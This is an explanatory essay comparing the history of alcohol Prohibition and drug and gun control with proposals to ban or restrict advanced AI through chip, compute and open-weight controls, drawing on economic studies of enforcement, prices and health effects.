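# What gun and drug control show about restricting advanced AI, and how enforcement effort grows with the degree of control

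## The comparison and the ideas it needs

Governments restrict many goods that people want, such as alcohol, drugs and guns. People now cite the history of those restrictions in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because some campaigners and legislators want to ban its most advanced forms. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay opposing it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now and not wait "for another warning shot". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a US bill to ban superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie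 Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that the sponsors themselves say AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw.

Some opponents of a ban on advanced AI argue that it would fail as bans on drugs and guns have. They reason that a ban leaves demand in place, so production moves to people and countries that ignore the law, and only people who obey the law go without the technology. Mindplex adapts an old gun-rights slogan, warning that if superintelligence is outlawed, "only outlaws will develop it". Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*, written for gun owners, argues that the logic of gun control fails for AI for much the same reasons.

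Others infer that restricting AI would resemble routine industry licensing. Few companies make the specialised hardware behind advanced AI and few buy it in bulk, so a government could register and inspect those companies, and most other people would notice nothing. Scott Alexander takes this view in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he compares AI chip factories with factories that make the anxiety medicine Xanax.

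### Ways of restricting a good

A prohibition is a legal ban on making, selling or holding a good. The United States once banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol by amending its Constitution, and had to amend it again to lift the ban. Licensing keeps the good legal for people or firms that hold a permit, such as bars with a liquor licence. Taxation lets anyone buy the good but raises its price, as with the tax drivers pay on every litre of petrol. Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports a widespread view that taxes often reach social goals more efficiently than direct orders.

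*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on an online forum, repeats a saying among economists that banning a good usually amounts to taxing it heavily. Buyers who still want the good pay smugglers extra for taking the risk. How much less they buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent.

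A dual-use technology, such as a kitchen knife, has both valuable and harmful uses. Restrictions on such technologies are the hardest to design because they also burden legitimate users. The Los Angeles Times (1993) contrasted guns with cocaine on this point. Cocaine comes from coca paste, but a gun comes from screws, springs and steel stock that have other uses, so a government trying to keep gun parts out would have to supervise a great deal of innocent trade. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to a 2023 call for a six-month pause, argued similarly that uranium and centrifuges have few uses, while data and computing power have an almost limitless number of lawful ones. It also described data and computing power as readily accessible, which is true of a laptop's worth of computing power but not of the quantities that go into a leading AI system.

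Every such rule has some leakage, which is forbidden access despite the rule, such as a sixteen-year-old drinking beer at a party. If an older cousin bought the beer legally and handed it over, the leakage came through diversion, which is the movement of a good from a legal, licensed channel to forbidden buyers. If the teenager brewed the beer at home, there was no diversion, and stricter checks at the shop would not have prevented the leakage. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* uses "diversion" for advanced chips that reach China through third countries despite American export rules.

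Substitution occurs when a government restricts one product, source or method and buyers or sellers switch to another. For example, drinkers in a county with no liquor shops drive to the next county.

A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few producers that controlling them means controlling most of the product. If one dairy supplies every shop in a town, an inspector can check nearly all the town's milk by visiting the dairy. Bunk's *When Prohibition Works* gives the example of Quaalude, a sedative that mostly disappeared after the American government banned its manufacture and pressed nearly every other government to do the same. People disagree about whether AI has a chokepoint. American export controls are based on the assumption that chips are one, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling has undermined enforcement and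 that a policy built around hardware no longer suits AI.

### What there is to restrict in AI

The behaviour of a modern AI model comes from a very large set of numbers called its weights. Developers produce the weights through a training run, in which computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly make small adjustments to the numbers to improve the model's output.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. People count the arithmetic in a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. They measure a facility's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. A facility with 2,000 chips, each half as fast as an H100, has a capacity of 1,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days it does as much arithmetic as a facility with ten times its capacity does in ten days, if both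 use their chips equally well. A limit on the size of facilities therefore slows a large training run but does not strictly rule it out.

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many simultaneous calculations that training needs. An H100, one such chip, costs about $40,000 by Alexander's figure, so phones and laptops, which sell for less, do not contain one. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI, says in *Building the Pause Button* that only a few companies can make the most powerful versions of this memory.

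A trained model's weights are a computer file. The developer can keep the file on its own machines and sell access to the model, or publish it, making the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, copy and run. According to Alexander, the most recent open-weight models as of 2026 cost more than $100 million to train. Copying one costs almost nothing. A government can look for expensive hardware in large buildings if it acts before training, but once the weights are published it has to look for a file.

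### Four degrees of control

The degree of control is how small a share of forbidden access the makers of a rule are willing to leave. A speed limit with an occasional patrol is a low degree of control, and the screening of airline passengers for guns is a high one. Four degrees matter for guns, drugs and AI:

1. Reducing average use. The government wants people to buy less in total and accepts that anyone determined can still buy. Cigarette taxes work this way.
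2. Keeping most buyers out. The ordinary buyer gives up, and a stubborn minority gets through. An age limit on alcohol is a rule of this kind.
3. Preventing large holdings. Small amounts may circulate, but nobody may gather a large stock. A fire code can allow a can of petrol in the garage and forbid a tank of it.
4. Preventing every single instance. One case counts as failure, as with a bomb on an aeroplane.

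The second degree often needs less force than people expect. A contributor to the discussion around Kotsko's *Every law is unenforceable* argues that simple barriers work on most users. The contributor's example is the Internet, which people once thought was beyond control because the dark web let anyone get round the rules. Most people never bothered, because the large platforms were more convenient.

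The third degree differs from the second in more than strictness. A government can ignore millions of gaming computers and still stop anyone from assembling a large data centre, which is much easier to find. Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together, depends on this. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The plan's reasoning for tolerating leakage on that scale is that a project that small would probably not get far before someone found it.

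The enforcement breaking point is the size of computing facility below which a control measure stops working. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a July 2026 post introducing a paper on how to verify AI agreements, suggests that every policy may have such a point, a number of FLOPs or H100-equivalents below which a training run is too small to police.

It matters most to people who believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. They need the fourth degree of control, but they may be able to reach it through the third. As long as building a superintelligence takes a huge facility, a government can prevent every superintelligence by preventing every huge facility. Better algorithms could change this by reducing the number of chips developers need. *Why a research ban?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for a ban, acknowledges that if people could ever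 train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, preventive measures would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. It therefore proposes stopping research into more efficient algorithms too, which is far more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

People who have different degrees of control in mind can look at the same leakage and disagree about whether a policy works. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argued that AI chips will go wherever they earn the most, and that holding them back takes ever more effort. A commenter who works on chip export policy replied that nobody can control 100% of the chips and nobody needs to, because the aim is to control enough of them, for enough of the time, to keep something like a ten-to-one American lead in compute. Both claims can be true, and after a further exchange with another reader, the post's author conceded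 that export controls on chips probably would matter.

### Drug control and drug approval

People debating AI draw two comparisons with drug regulation that are easy to confuse. Drug control means keeping people from a substance, as police and customs officers try to do with heroin. Drug approval means testing a medicine before anyone may sell it. In the United States, the company supplies trial results and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges them. Xanax was approved as a medicine and is also a controlled substance, but Alexander's comparison concerns the controls.

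Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, bases his argument on how other powerful technologies are regulated, with medicines as a leading example. According to Metaverse Imagen's debate summary, *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, he would ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it and the public strongly supports building it.

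An approval rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it works largely because the developer wants to sell openly. A drug company with factories and shareholders has a lot to lose by selling an untested pill, while a heroin dealer wouldn't apply for approval in the first place. The failures of drug enforcement are therefore weak evidence against an approval rule for companies that sell AI to the public, and better evidence about people who would train a model in secret. An approval rule still needs some control behind it, or a developer could skip the test. The analogy is also weaker on timing, because the FDA judges a pill that already exists, whereas Tegmark's rule would apply before there was any superintelligence to test.

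### Other precedents, and what guns and drugs add

Policy research on AI usually draws on precedents other than guns and drugs. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Influential people were already proposing to borrow from how these four technologies were governed, and the technologies differ enough to offer different lessons.

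President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten states have ever acquired them. Vermeer observes that non-proliferation efforts focused on physical things that inspectors can track, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Efforts to control encryption were less successful. The American government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export for about two decades. The rules probably slowed the spread of encryption, but motivated users got it anyway. American software firms also appear to have lost sales to foreign rivals, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted for years.

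In the 1970s, scientists agreed to pause certain genetic engineering experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere kept to the pause until researchers had agreed on safety rules. In 2018, though, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of Chinese regulations. The American government paid for much of the early work on the Internet and then deliberately left the technology to private bodies.

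Vermeer finds no perfect analogue among the four. The nuclear model could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. The encryption case is a warning against any policy that depends on controlling the spread of software or model weights. In arguing for a treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

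Nearly all of these precedents concern governments, laboratories or large companies. The general public never wanted enriched uranium. Encryption did become a mass-market product, but the export rules applied to its sellers, not to people using it at home. Guns and drugs are different because millions of people want them, most buy them in small amounts, and many will break the law to get them. There are also decades of figures on prices, seizures, arrests and deaths, covering periods when governments tightened the rules and periods when they loosened them.

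Broader tallies of banned technologies are a poor substitute for those figures. In The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly plots how long past prohibitions on technologies lasted and finds that they have grown shorter as technology has sped up. But his chart includes only prohibitions that have ended. A ban that began ten years before he made the chart could appear in it only if it lasted less than ten years, so recent bans would look short even if most were still in force.

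The obvious weakness in comparing AI to guns and drugs is the difference in scale. Training a leading model takes a building full of $40,000 chips, while a cocaine user needs only a gram. The record of gun and drug control is probably a better guide to restricting open-weight models, which small users can copy at home, than to restricting the training runs that produce them.

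## Alcohol prohibition in the United States, 1920 to 1933

A ban on the alcohol trade took effect across the United States on January 17, 1920, and lasted almost fourteen years. The Eighteenth Amendment prohibited the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of intoxicating liquor for drinking. Congress defined "intoxicating" in the National Prohibition Act of 1919, usually called the Volstead Act. It set the limit at half a percent of alcohol, so even weak beer was illegal. *Prohibition in the Federal Courts*, a Federal Judicial Center history, reports that the War Department had used a limit of 1.4% when it kept drink from soldiers in 1917.

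### What stayed legal

Drinking remained legal. The *National Prohibition Act* (1919) banned possessing liquor "except as authorized", with broad exceptions. One clause, quoted in the Florida Supreme Court's *Hall v. Moran* (1921), let people keep liquor in their homes, and those who could afford it stocked up before the ban took effect. Churches could buy wine, doctors could prescribe whiskey, and manufacturers with permits could buy alcohol for medicines, flavourings and industrial products.

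People could also make "non-intoxicating" cider and fruit juice at home. According to Time's *Prohibition*, federal judge Morris Soper ruled that the half-percent limit did not apply to these home producers. Time also reported that farmers had demanded the home-production clause in return for supporting Prohibition. Grape growers soon used it to supply city drinkers. One vineyard promised to ship grape juice that would ferment into champagne in the buyer's home.

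George Remus, a Chicago lawyer, made a fortune from the medical exception. He set up a pharmaceutical business, bought several distilleries along with their stocks of whiskey, and had his own shipments hijacked so that the whiskey reached bootleggers. The diverted whiskey had left government-supervised warehouses with its paperwork in order.

### Enforcement

The federal Prohibition agency's annual budget roughly tripled during the 1920s, from $4.4 million to $13.4 million. The Coast Guard spent about another $13 million a year on stopping smugglers. By the end of the decade, the two together were spending a little over 20 cents per American each year. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Volstead Act*, 134 agents covered Illinois, Iowa and parts of Wisconsin, or about one for every 66,000 people in Illinois and Iowa alone.

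An encyclopedia entry, *National Prohibition Act (1919)*, lists penalties that included fines of up to $1,000 (about two-thirds of a typical family's yearly income), up to six months in prison, and the loss of any vehicle used in the crime. Imposing these penalties required catching and trying offenders. The Amendment gave the states and the federal government "concurrent power" to enforce the ban, but some states made little effort. Only federal courts could hear criminal prosecutions under the Volstead Act, and according to the Federal Judicial Center, the number of cases overwhelmed them.

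Corruption weakened enforcement further. Chicago's police chief said that 60% of his officers were in the bootleg business. Remus paid off police and other officials. While he was in prison, an undercover Prohibition agent befriended him, learned about his finances, began an affair with his wife and plotted with her to take his money.

### How much people drank

Nobody kept reliable records of alcohol sales during Prohibition, so economists have to infer drinking from its consequences. The best-known estimates come from Miron and Zwiebel's 1991 paper, *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, which used deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They measured how each of these moves with drinking in years that have sales figures, then used that relationship to estimate drinking in years that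 don't. For example, if alcoholism deaths normally rise and fall in proportion to drinking, a year with 40% fewer deaths probably had about 40% less drinking.

Miron and Zwiebel estimated that drinking initially fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. Drinking changed little immediately after repeal.

All four measures have flaws. Arrests depend on how hard the police look. Poisoned liquor may add to recorded alcoholism deaths even if people drink no more. Cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, but a damaged liver can partly recover, so cirrhosis deaths may fall soon after people stop drinking and rise only slowly after they start again.

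*Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) concluded that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10–20%, though its individual estimates ranged from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase. Earlier writers had credited Prohibition with cutting the death rate by almost half. The rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997, but it had been falling since 1908 and was already close to its 1920 level by 1919. State-level bans do not seem to explain the early decline, because the sharpest falls came in states that had no ban, such as New York and Pennsylvania.

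They also found that a 1% change in drinking goes with a change of roughly 0.4–0.7% in cirrhosis deaths. On that basis, a 10–20% fall in cirrhosis would mean drinking fell by about 15–50%. That range fits Miron and Zwiebel's figures for the later years of Prohibition, but not the 70% drop at the start. Cirrhosis also reflects heavy drinking better than moderate drinking, so a large fall in moderate drinking might not show up in the cirrhosis figures.

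Miron (1999) was more sceptical, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggested that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much.

Figures for the years after repeal suggest a larger effect. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) reports that recorded alcohol consumption per person in 1934 was only 37% of its 1910 peak and did not pass that peak until the 1970s. Recorded consumption excludes alcohol still bought from bootleggers, though, and the Great Depression had left people with less to spend. Jacks and colleagues note that consumption of cigarettes, which were not banned, fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1933. That fall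 is far too small to make the Depression a likely explanation for most of the drop in drinking.

### Health after repeal

Repeal is easier to study than Prohibition because it came at different times in different places. In 2,120 counties, at least some alcohol sales were legal by 1935, while 991 counties still allowed none. Researchers can therefore compare changes in death rates between counties that went "wet" and those that stayed "dry".

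Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that went wet and by 4.7% in neighboring dry counties, presumably because people crossed the county line to buy alcohol. By these estimates, repeal may have led to 26,960 infant deaths. The obvious explanation is drinking during pregnancy, since the public then knew little about its dangers. But as Jacks and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier draft, no data exist on how much mothers drank, and fathers' drinking could have done some of the harm through violence or lost household money.

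The damage also seems to have lasted. Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues (2023) found in *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* that, among people born in the 1930s, birth in a wet state raised the death rate between 1990 and 2004 by 3.3%. Children who were already a few years old when their state went wet showed no comparable increase, which points to exposure before birth as the cause. The extra deaths came from heart disease and stroke, with no increase in deaths from car accidents.

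People born in counties that went dry in the early twentieth century lived 0.17 years longer on average, or about two months, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025). The gain could be as large as 1.7 years for children whose mothers would otherwise have drunk. A 2023 press release from the university, *Prohibition may have extended life for those born in dry counties*, mistakenly gave 1.7 years as the average for everyone born in a dry county.

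Evidence on the state bans that came before national Prohibition is more mixed. Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that the bans significantly reduced deaths, while Dills and Miron found almost no effect on cirrhosis. Law and Marks accounted for which counties were already dry, but Jacks and colleagues warn that the historical dataset used for this has many errors. In the few states they checked closely, about three-quarters of the entries were wrong.

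The findings on infants suggest that Prohibition noticeably reduced drinking. If everyone who wanted alcohol could already get it in 1933, opening legal shops should have had little effect on newborns.

### Spirits, poison and murder

Bootleggers had good reason to prefer whiskey to beer, because avoiding detection was their largest cost and a truck of whiskey holds many more drinks than a truck of beer. Thornton (1991) makes this argument in *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. The paper cites prices collected by Irving Fisher, an economist who thought Prohibition was working. The price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by only 270%. Thornton says Americans ended up drinking more spirits than before the ban. People also see this shift toward stronger products in modern drug markets.

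General inflation accounts for part of these price rises. According to Dills and Miron, prices in general had risen by about 75% over the same years. Adjusted for inflation, Fisher's figures imply that spirits cost about twice as much as before and beer between four and five times as much. Some of the lowest prices recorded during Prohibition were below the old legal prices even without adjusting for inflation.

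Drinkers also could not tell what was in the bottle. Bootleggers bought industrial alcohol and redistilled it. In the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring manufacturers to add much more methanol, a poison that redistilling barely removes. Over three days in October 1928, methanol poisoning killed 25 people in New York City. Estimates of the national toll range from 1,600 to 11,700 deaths a year.

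Jacks and colleagues' study of cities gives a firmer estimate, that deaths from accidents other than car accidents fell by 11.6% in cities that allowed alcohol after repeal, or 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year. They think most of the prevented deaths would have been poisonings, but the city records don't separate poisonings from other causes in the category, such as lightning strikes. They still judge that repeal was probably bad for public health in the short run, because infant deaths rose by more than these accidental deaths fell.

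The evidence that Prohibition increased murder is weaker than Prohibition's reputation for gang violence suggests. An early draft by Jacks and colleagues reported that homicide rates fell by 14.7% in cities where alcohol became legal, but their 2023 revision found no discernible effect. The revision's main estimates exclude the 17 cities with more than 400,000 people, including Chicago and New York, so the finding may not apply to the places most famous for gangsters. The national homicide rate did rise during Prohibition. Jacks and colleagues also cite Owens, who found that Prohibition mainly changed the ages of murder victims, concentrating deaths in a narrower range, much as illegal markets do today.

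### Why repeal came

Support for Prohibition declined during the 1920s as people saw crime rising and came to doubt that the law worked. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, a history of American alcohol policy, quotes a commission's view that many Americans found the ban "an intolerable abridgement of personal freedom", even though problem drinking fell substantially in the early years.

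The Depression then made the lost tax money hard to ignore. Alcohol taxes had supplied about 15% of all government revenue before 1920, and in 1919 the federal government alone collected nearly $500 million from them. That was almost twenty times what the federal agency and the Coast Guard together spent on enforcement each year by the end of the 1920s. Some very rich Americans financed the repeal campaign, hoping that alcohol taxes would spare them higher income and inheritance taxes.

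President Roosevelt legalised low-alcohol beer and wine in March 1933, and the Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition on December 5. States could keep their own bans, and many let counties or cities vote on whether to ban alcohol. Eight states were still dry in 1935.

### Did Prohibition fail?

If the aim was to reduce average alcohol use, Prohibition probably succeeded, although the effect shrank over time and its later size is still disputed. It may have seemed a bigger failure than it was because journalists and film-makers mostly described the biggest cities. Jacks and colleagues question whether Chicago, New York and San Francisco were ever really dry.

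It is harder to say whether Prohibition kept most buyers out, because the estimates measure total alcohol consumption, not the number of drinkers. A one-third fall could mean that a third of drinkers quit drinking, or that everyone drank a third less. Some groups may have drunk more, since historians report that speakeasies and private parties attracted women who would not have gone to the old saloons.

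Prohibition was more effective against large legal producers than against small illegal ones. Brewing had been the country's fifth-largest manufacturing industry, making nearly 19 gallons of beer a year for every American, and an industry that size could not keep selling openly. Smugglers, home producers and small distillers took over part of its market because home-made alcohol was an acceptable substitute for factory-made alcohol.

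Congress never seriously tried to prevent all drinking. That would have meant searching millions of kitchens and cellars, and the Volstead Act let people keep liquor in their homes.

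## Cocaine and heroin enforcement since 1980

The United States gave up its ban on alcohol after fourteen years, but it has kept cocaine and heroin illegal for about a century. Since 1980 the ban itself has hardly changed, but sellers have been punished much more heavily, so the period shows what a government gets by enforcing an existing ban harder. In 1980, American prisons held about 24,000 people whose main offence was a drug crime, and in 2000 they held nearly 400,000 (Kuziemko and Levitt 2004, *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*). Caulkins and Reuter (2010) estimate in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* that by about 2007 American governments were spending some $40 billion a year on drug control, roughly three-quarters of it on enforcement.

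### Risks and prices

Much of the economics of drug enforcement starts from *Risks and Prices*, which Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman published in 1986. They assumed that dealers sell drugs to make money, and so will charge more or quit when their costs or risks rise.

Seizures directly raise traffickers' costs. If police seize a third of the cocaine traffickers ship, traffickers must ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram users consume, and the price has to cover the lost half-kilogram.

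Dealers demand more money for work that could send them to prison, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places. In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, dealers who would accept a particular prison term in return for $500,000 will want about $250,000 to take a 50% chance of getting it. Dealers also want compensation for the risk that other criminals will rob, injure or kill them.

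Each seller passes these costs on to the next, and the user pays the total. Enforcement therefore works much like a tax, a comparison Becker, Murphy and Grossman develop in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. If demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement leads users to buy somewhat less but spend more in total, which increases dealers' revenue and perhaps also the number of thefts users commit to pay for drugs.

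Caulkins and Reuter divided up the retail price of cocaine in 1990 as follows:

| What the buyer paid for | Share of the price |
|---|---|
| Wholesale cocaine in Colombia | 1% |
| Smuggling into the United States | 12% |
| Retail sellers' time | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Replacing seized drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | about 2% |
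| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33% |

The smuggling share is also almost all payment for risk. Sending a kilogram of a legal product from Bogotá to Miami by courier would cost less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same trip. The figure for violence comes from Washington, DC, in the late 1980s, when drug markets were near their peak, so it may be too high for other places and later years.

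Most of the price increase happens close to the user. In figures from 2009, a kilogram of pure cocaine cost about $800 at the farm, $2,400 at export, $19,000 wholesale in Los Angeles and $122,000 on the street. Retail dealers add so much because they spread their risk over few grams. For example, a smuggler who wants to make $5 million a year from moving 500 kilograms has to add $10 to the price of a gram, while a street dealer who wants to make $50,000 from selling half a kilogram has to add $100.

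### Seizures near the source

Because cocaine is cheap near the source, traffickers can easily replace what they lose there. *Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction* (Reuter, 1988) put the cost of replacing a kilogram in the mid-1980s at about $5,000 in Bolivia and almost $45,000 in Chicago. Reuter compares this to destroying tanks in a war. A tank destroyed just short of the front is a greater loss than one destroyed beside the factory, because the enemy must build a replacement and also get it through the whole dangerous journey again.

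Government agencies tended to measure success by the weight of drugs they seized. Seizures of cocaine bound for the United States rose from 1.7 tons in 1981 to 25 tons in 1985, or from about 3% of imports to about 20%, while cocaine became cheaper. Kuziemko and Levitt cite a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimate that the world produced 700 tons of cocaine in 1996 and governments seized more than 200 tons.

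The effect on street prices is less clear when border enforcement does make imports more expensive. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, and tougher border control raises the import price to $75,000. If later sellers just pass on the extra $25,000, the street price rises by about 5%. But some of their costs may rise with the value of the drug, since a more valuable stash attracts more thieves. If all their costs rose in proportion, the street price would rise by 50%. Import and street prices for cocaine did fall roughly in proportion in the 1980s and early 1990s, but something else may have pushed both down. Caulkins and Reuter regard the question as open.

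The case against enforcement in producing countries is stronger, because prices there are only 1–2% of the retail price. Coca leaf prices in Peru have fluctuated greatly with little or no visible effect on the price of crack in Los Angeles.

Smugglers also adapt. As the Coast Guard intercepted more marijuana at sea, smugglers split their cargoes, and the average seizure fell from ten tons in 1978 to five in 1986. Reuter described a computer simulation in which cocaine smugglers choose among eleven routes, with a 20% chance of losing a shipment on ten of them and a 10% chance on the eleventh. Raising the risk to 50% on a few routes made little difference, because smugglers moved to the rest. Consumption fell by 15% when five routes were high-risk and by about 24% when ten were, but Reuter doubted that any government could make every air and sea route that risky at once.

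### More prisoners, lower prices

Cocaine and heroin prices fell while imprisonment rose hugely, though they should have risen if dealers charge for risk. Caulkins and Reuter think a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was probably more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?* (Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, 2006) puts the fall in both drugs' prices at about 80% between 1980 and 2000. These prices allow for inflation and purity, so a $100 gram that is half cocaine counts as $200 per pure gram.

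Each dealer's risk of imprisonment probably rose, because the number of dealers is unlikely to have grown as fast as the number of prisoners. The estimated numbers of frequent cocaine and heroin users each fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, and there is no sign that the number of dealers per user rose much.

Prices fell fastest in the 1980s, when cocaine consumption was still growing, so falling demand does not explain that drop. Falling demand may account for some of the slow decline after 1990.

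Growth in the cocaine market may have weakened enforcement. If a drug market grows tenfold while police and prison resources grow fivefold, the risk for each kilogram sold falls by half. Kleiman called this "enforcement swamping". It might even explain why heroin became cheaper, since the cocaine boom kept police busy. But the cocaine market had stopped growing by about 1990, and prices did not recover even though imprisonment kept rising.

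Smugglers and dealers also became more efficient. The main smuggling route shifted from Miami to the Mexican border, and selling moved from nightclubs to full-time dealers on street corners. Caulkins and colleagues doubt that learning explains much of the later decline, because few people entered the trade after the late 1980s and dealers probably learn most of what they need in their first few years.

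Another possibility is that dealing became less dangerous. People over 40 made up 15% of those entering treatment for cocaine in 1992 and 47% in 2006. Older users and dealers are probably less violent than young ones. If violence accounted for a third of the price in the late 1980s, a safer trade could have lowered the price a good deal, but there is very little direct evidence on this.

Caulkins and colleagues also suggest that arrests can lower drug prices. In their model, dealers compete for the spots where police are least likely to catch them, such as a corner with clear sight-lines and several escape routes. The most violent dealer gets the best spot. When police arrest that dealer, each of the others moves to a safer spot, and a newcomer finds it worthwhile to take the last one. The market then has the same number of dealers and the same costs as before, so the price doesn't change.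 But if the arrested dealer had also been injuring rivals, their costs fall and the price may drop, though the model shows only that this is possible.

Dealers may also respond slowly to tougher sentences, since people are bad at judging distant and uncertain punishments. People who leave prison with a criminal record often struggle to find legal work, so some return to dealing and replace newly arrested dealers. Caulkins and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that nobody had adequately explained the fall in prices.

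### What extra enforcement adds

Prices might have fallen even further without the extra enforcement. Kuziemko and Levitt tested this by checking whether cocaine prices rose, relative to the national trend, in American states that arrested more drug offenders or sent more of those they arrested to prison. They used the prices that undercover DEA agents had paid. They estimated that tougher punishment between 1985 and 1996 made cocaine 5–15% more expensive than it would otherwise have been. The estimate in their earlier working paper, Kuziemko and Levitt (2001), was 10–15%.

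Most of this effect came from arrests. The increase in arrests was associated with a price rise of about 6–11%. The increase in the share of arrests that led to prison was associated with a price change between a 1% fall and a 4% rise, and none of the prison estimates was statistically significant. The arrest result is also uncertain, because a state where drug dealing is growing may make more arrests even if each dealer is no more likely to be caught. In addition, the agents' purchases were not a random sample of drug sales.

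If users buy 1% less for every 1% rise in price, the extra punishment cut cocaine use by 5–15%. Kuziemko and Levitt thought this reduction was unlikely to justify the cost of the punishment, even after counting a small reduction in other crimes.

Rydell and Everingham (1994), in *Controlling Cocaine*, a RAND study, compared the cost of cutting American cocaine use by one percent in four ways. They calculated how much more each programme would have to spend in one year for its effects over 15 years, discounted to the present, to add up to 1% of a year's consumption:

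- $783 million for source-country control, meaning crop eradication and seizures in the countries that produce cocaine.
- $366 million for interdiction, meaning seizures on the way to the United States and at its borders.
- $246 million for domestic enforcement, meaning arrests, seizures and imprisonment inside the country.
- $34 million for treating heavy users.

They estimated that the extra $246 million for domestic enforcement would cost dealers about $750 million, or 2% of the $37.6 billion that users spent on cocaine each year. The price would therefore rise by about 2%. They assumed that each 1% rise in price reduces use by 0.5%, so use would fall by 1%. Treatment reduces use without raising the price. Most patients stop taking cocaine during treatment, and some stay off it afterwards.

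The elasticity is very uncertain. Kuziemko and Levitt cite estimates for hard drugs from 0.2 to 1.8. But it would have to be about 3.5 before domestic enforcement became as cheap as treatment, so treatment is cheaper across that whole range. The treatment figure depends more on how many patients would have quit anyway. Studies of interdiction usually assume that later sellers pass on only the increase in the import price. Interdiction would look better if street prices rose in proportion to import prices.

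*Enforcement or Treatment?*, a 1996 journal article by Rydell, Caulkins and Everingham based on the same research, again found treatment by far the most cost-effective. The ranking does not show that any of the programmes is worth its cost. Rydell and Everingham warned that treatment might be "the least ineffective of four ineffective programs", in a passage reprinted in Drug Policy Facts' *Cost Effectiveness of Treatment Compared with Supply Control Measures*.

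Twenty years after the RAND study, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* and still found little evidence that more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raise prices, even at the level of the trade that police target. The studies were few and measured enforcement and prices in many different ways. An effect as small as the one Kuziemko and Levitt estimated would be easy to miss in such data, so the review does not show that the effect is zero. Pollack and Reuter still argued that some rich countries should probably spend less on enforcement, because those countries imprison so many people partly in the belief that doing so raises prices.

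### What illegality itself adds

A ban can make a drug much more expensive even if enforcing the ban harder adds little to its price, so legal cocaine could cost much less than illegal cocaine.

Illegal businesses cannot work efficiently. Cocaine dealers dilute and package their product by hand, because police could easily find and seize machines that would do the work far more cheaply. They keep little stock and spend time watching for police and robbers. They also cannot sue a supplier who cheats them. Moderate enforcement is enough to force dealers to work this way, and doubling prison sentences does not make their methods twice as inefficient.

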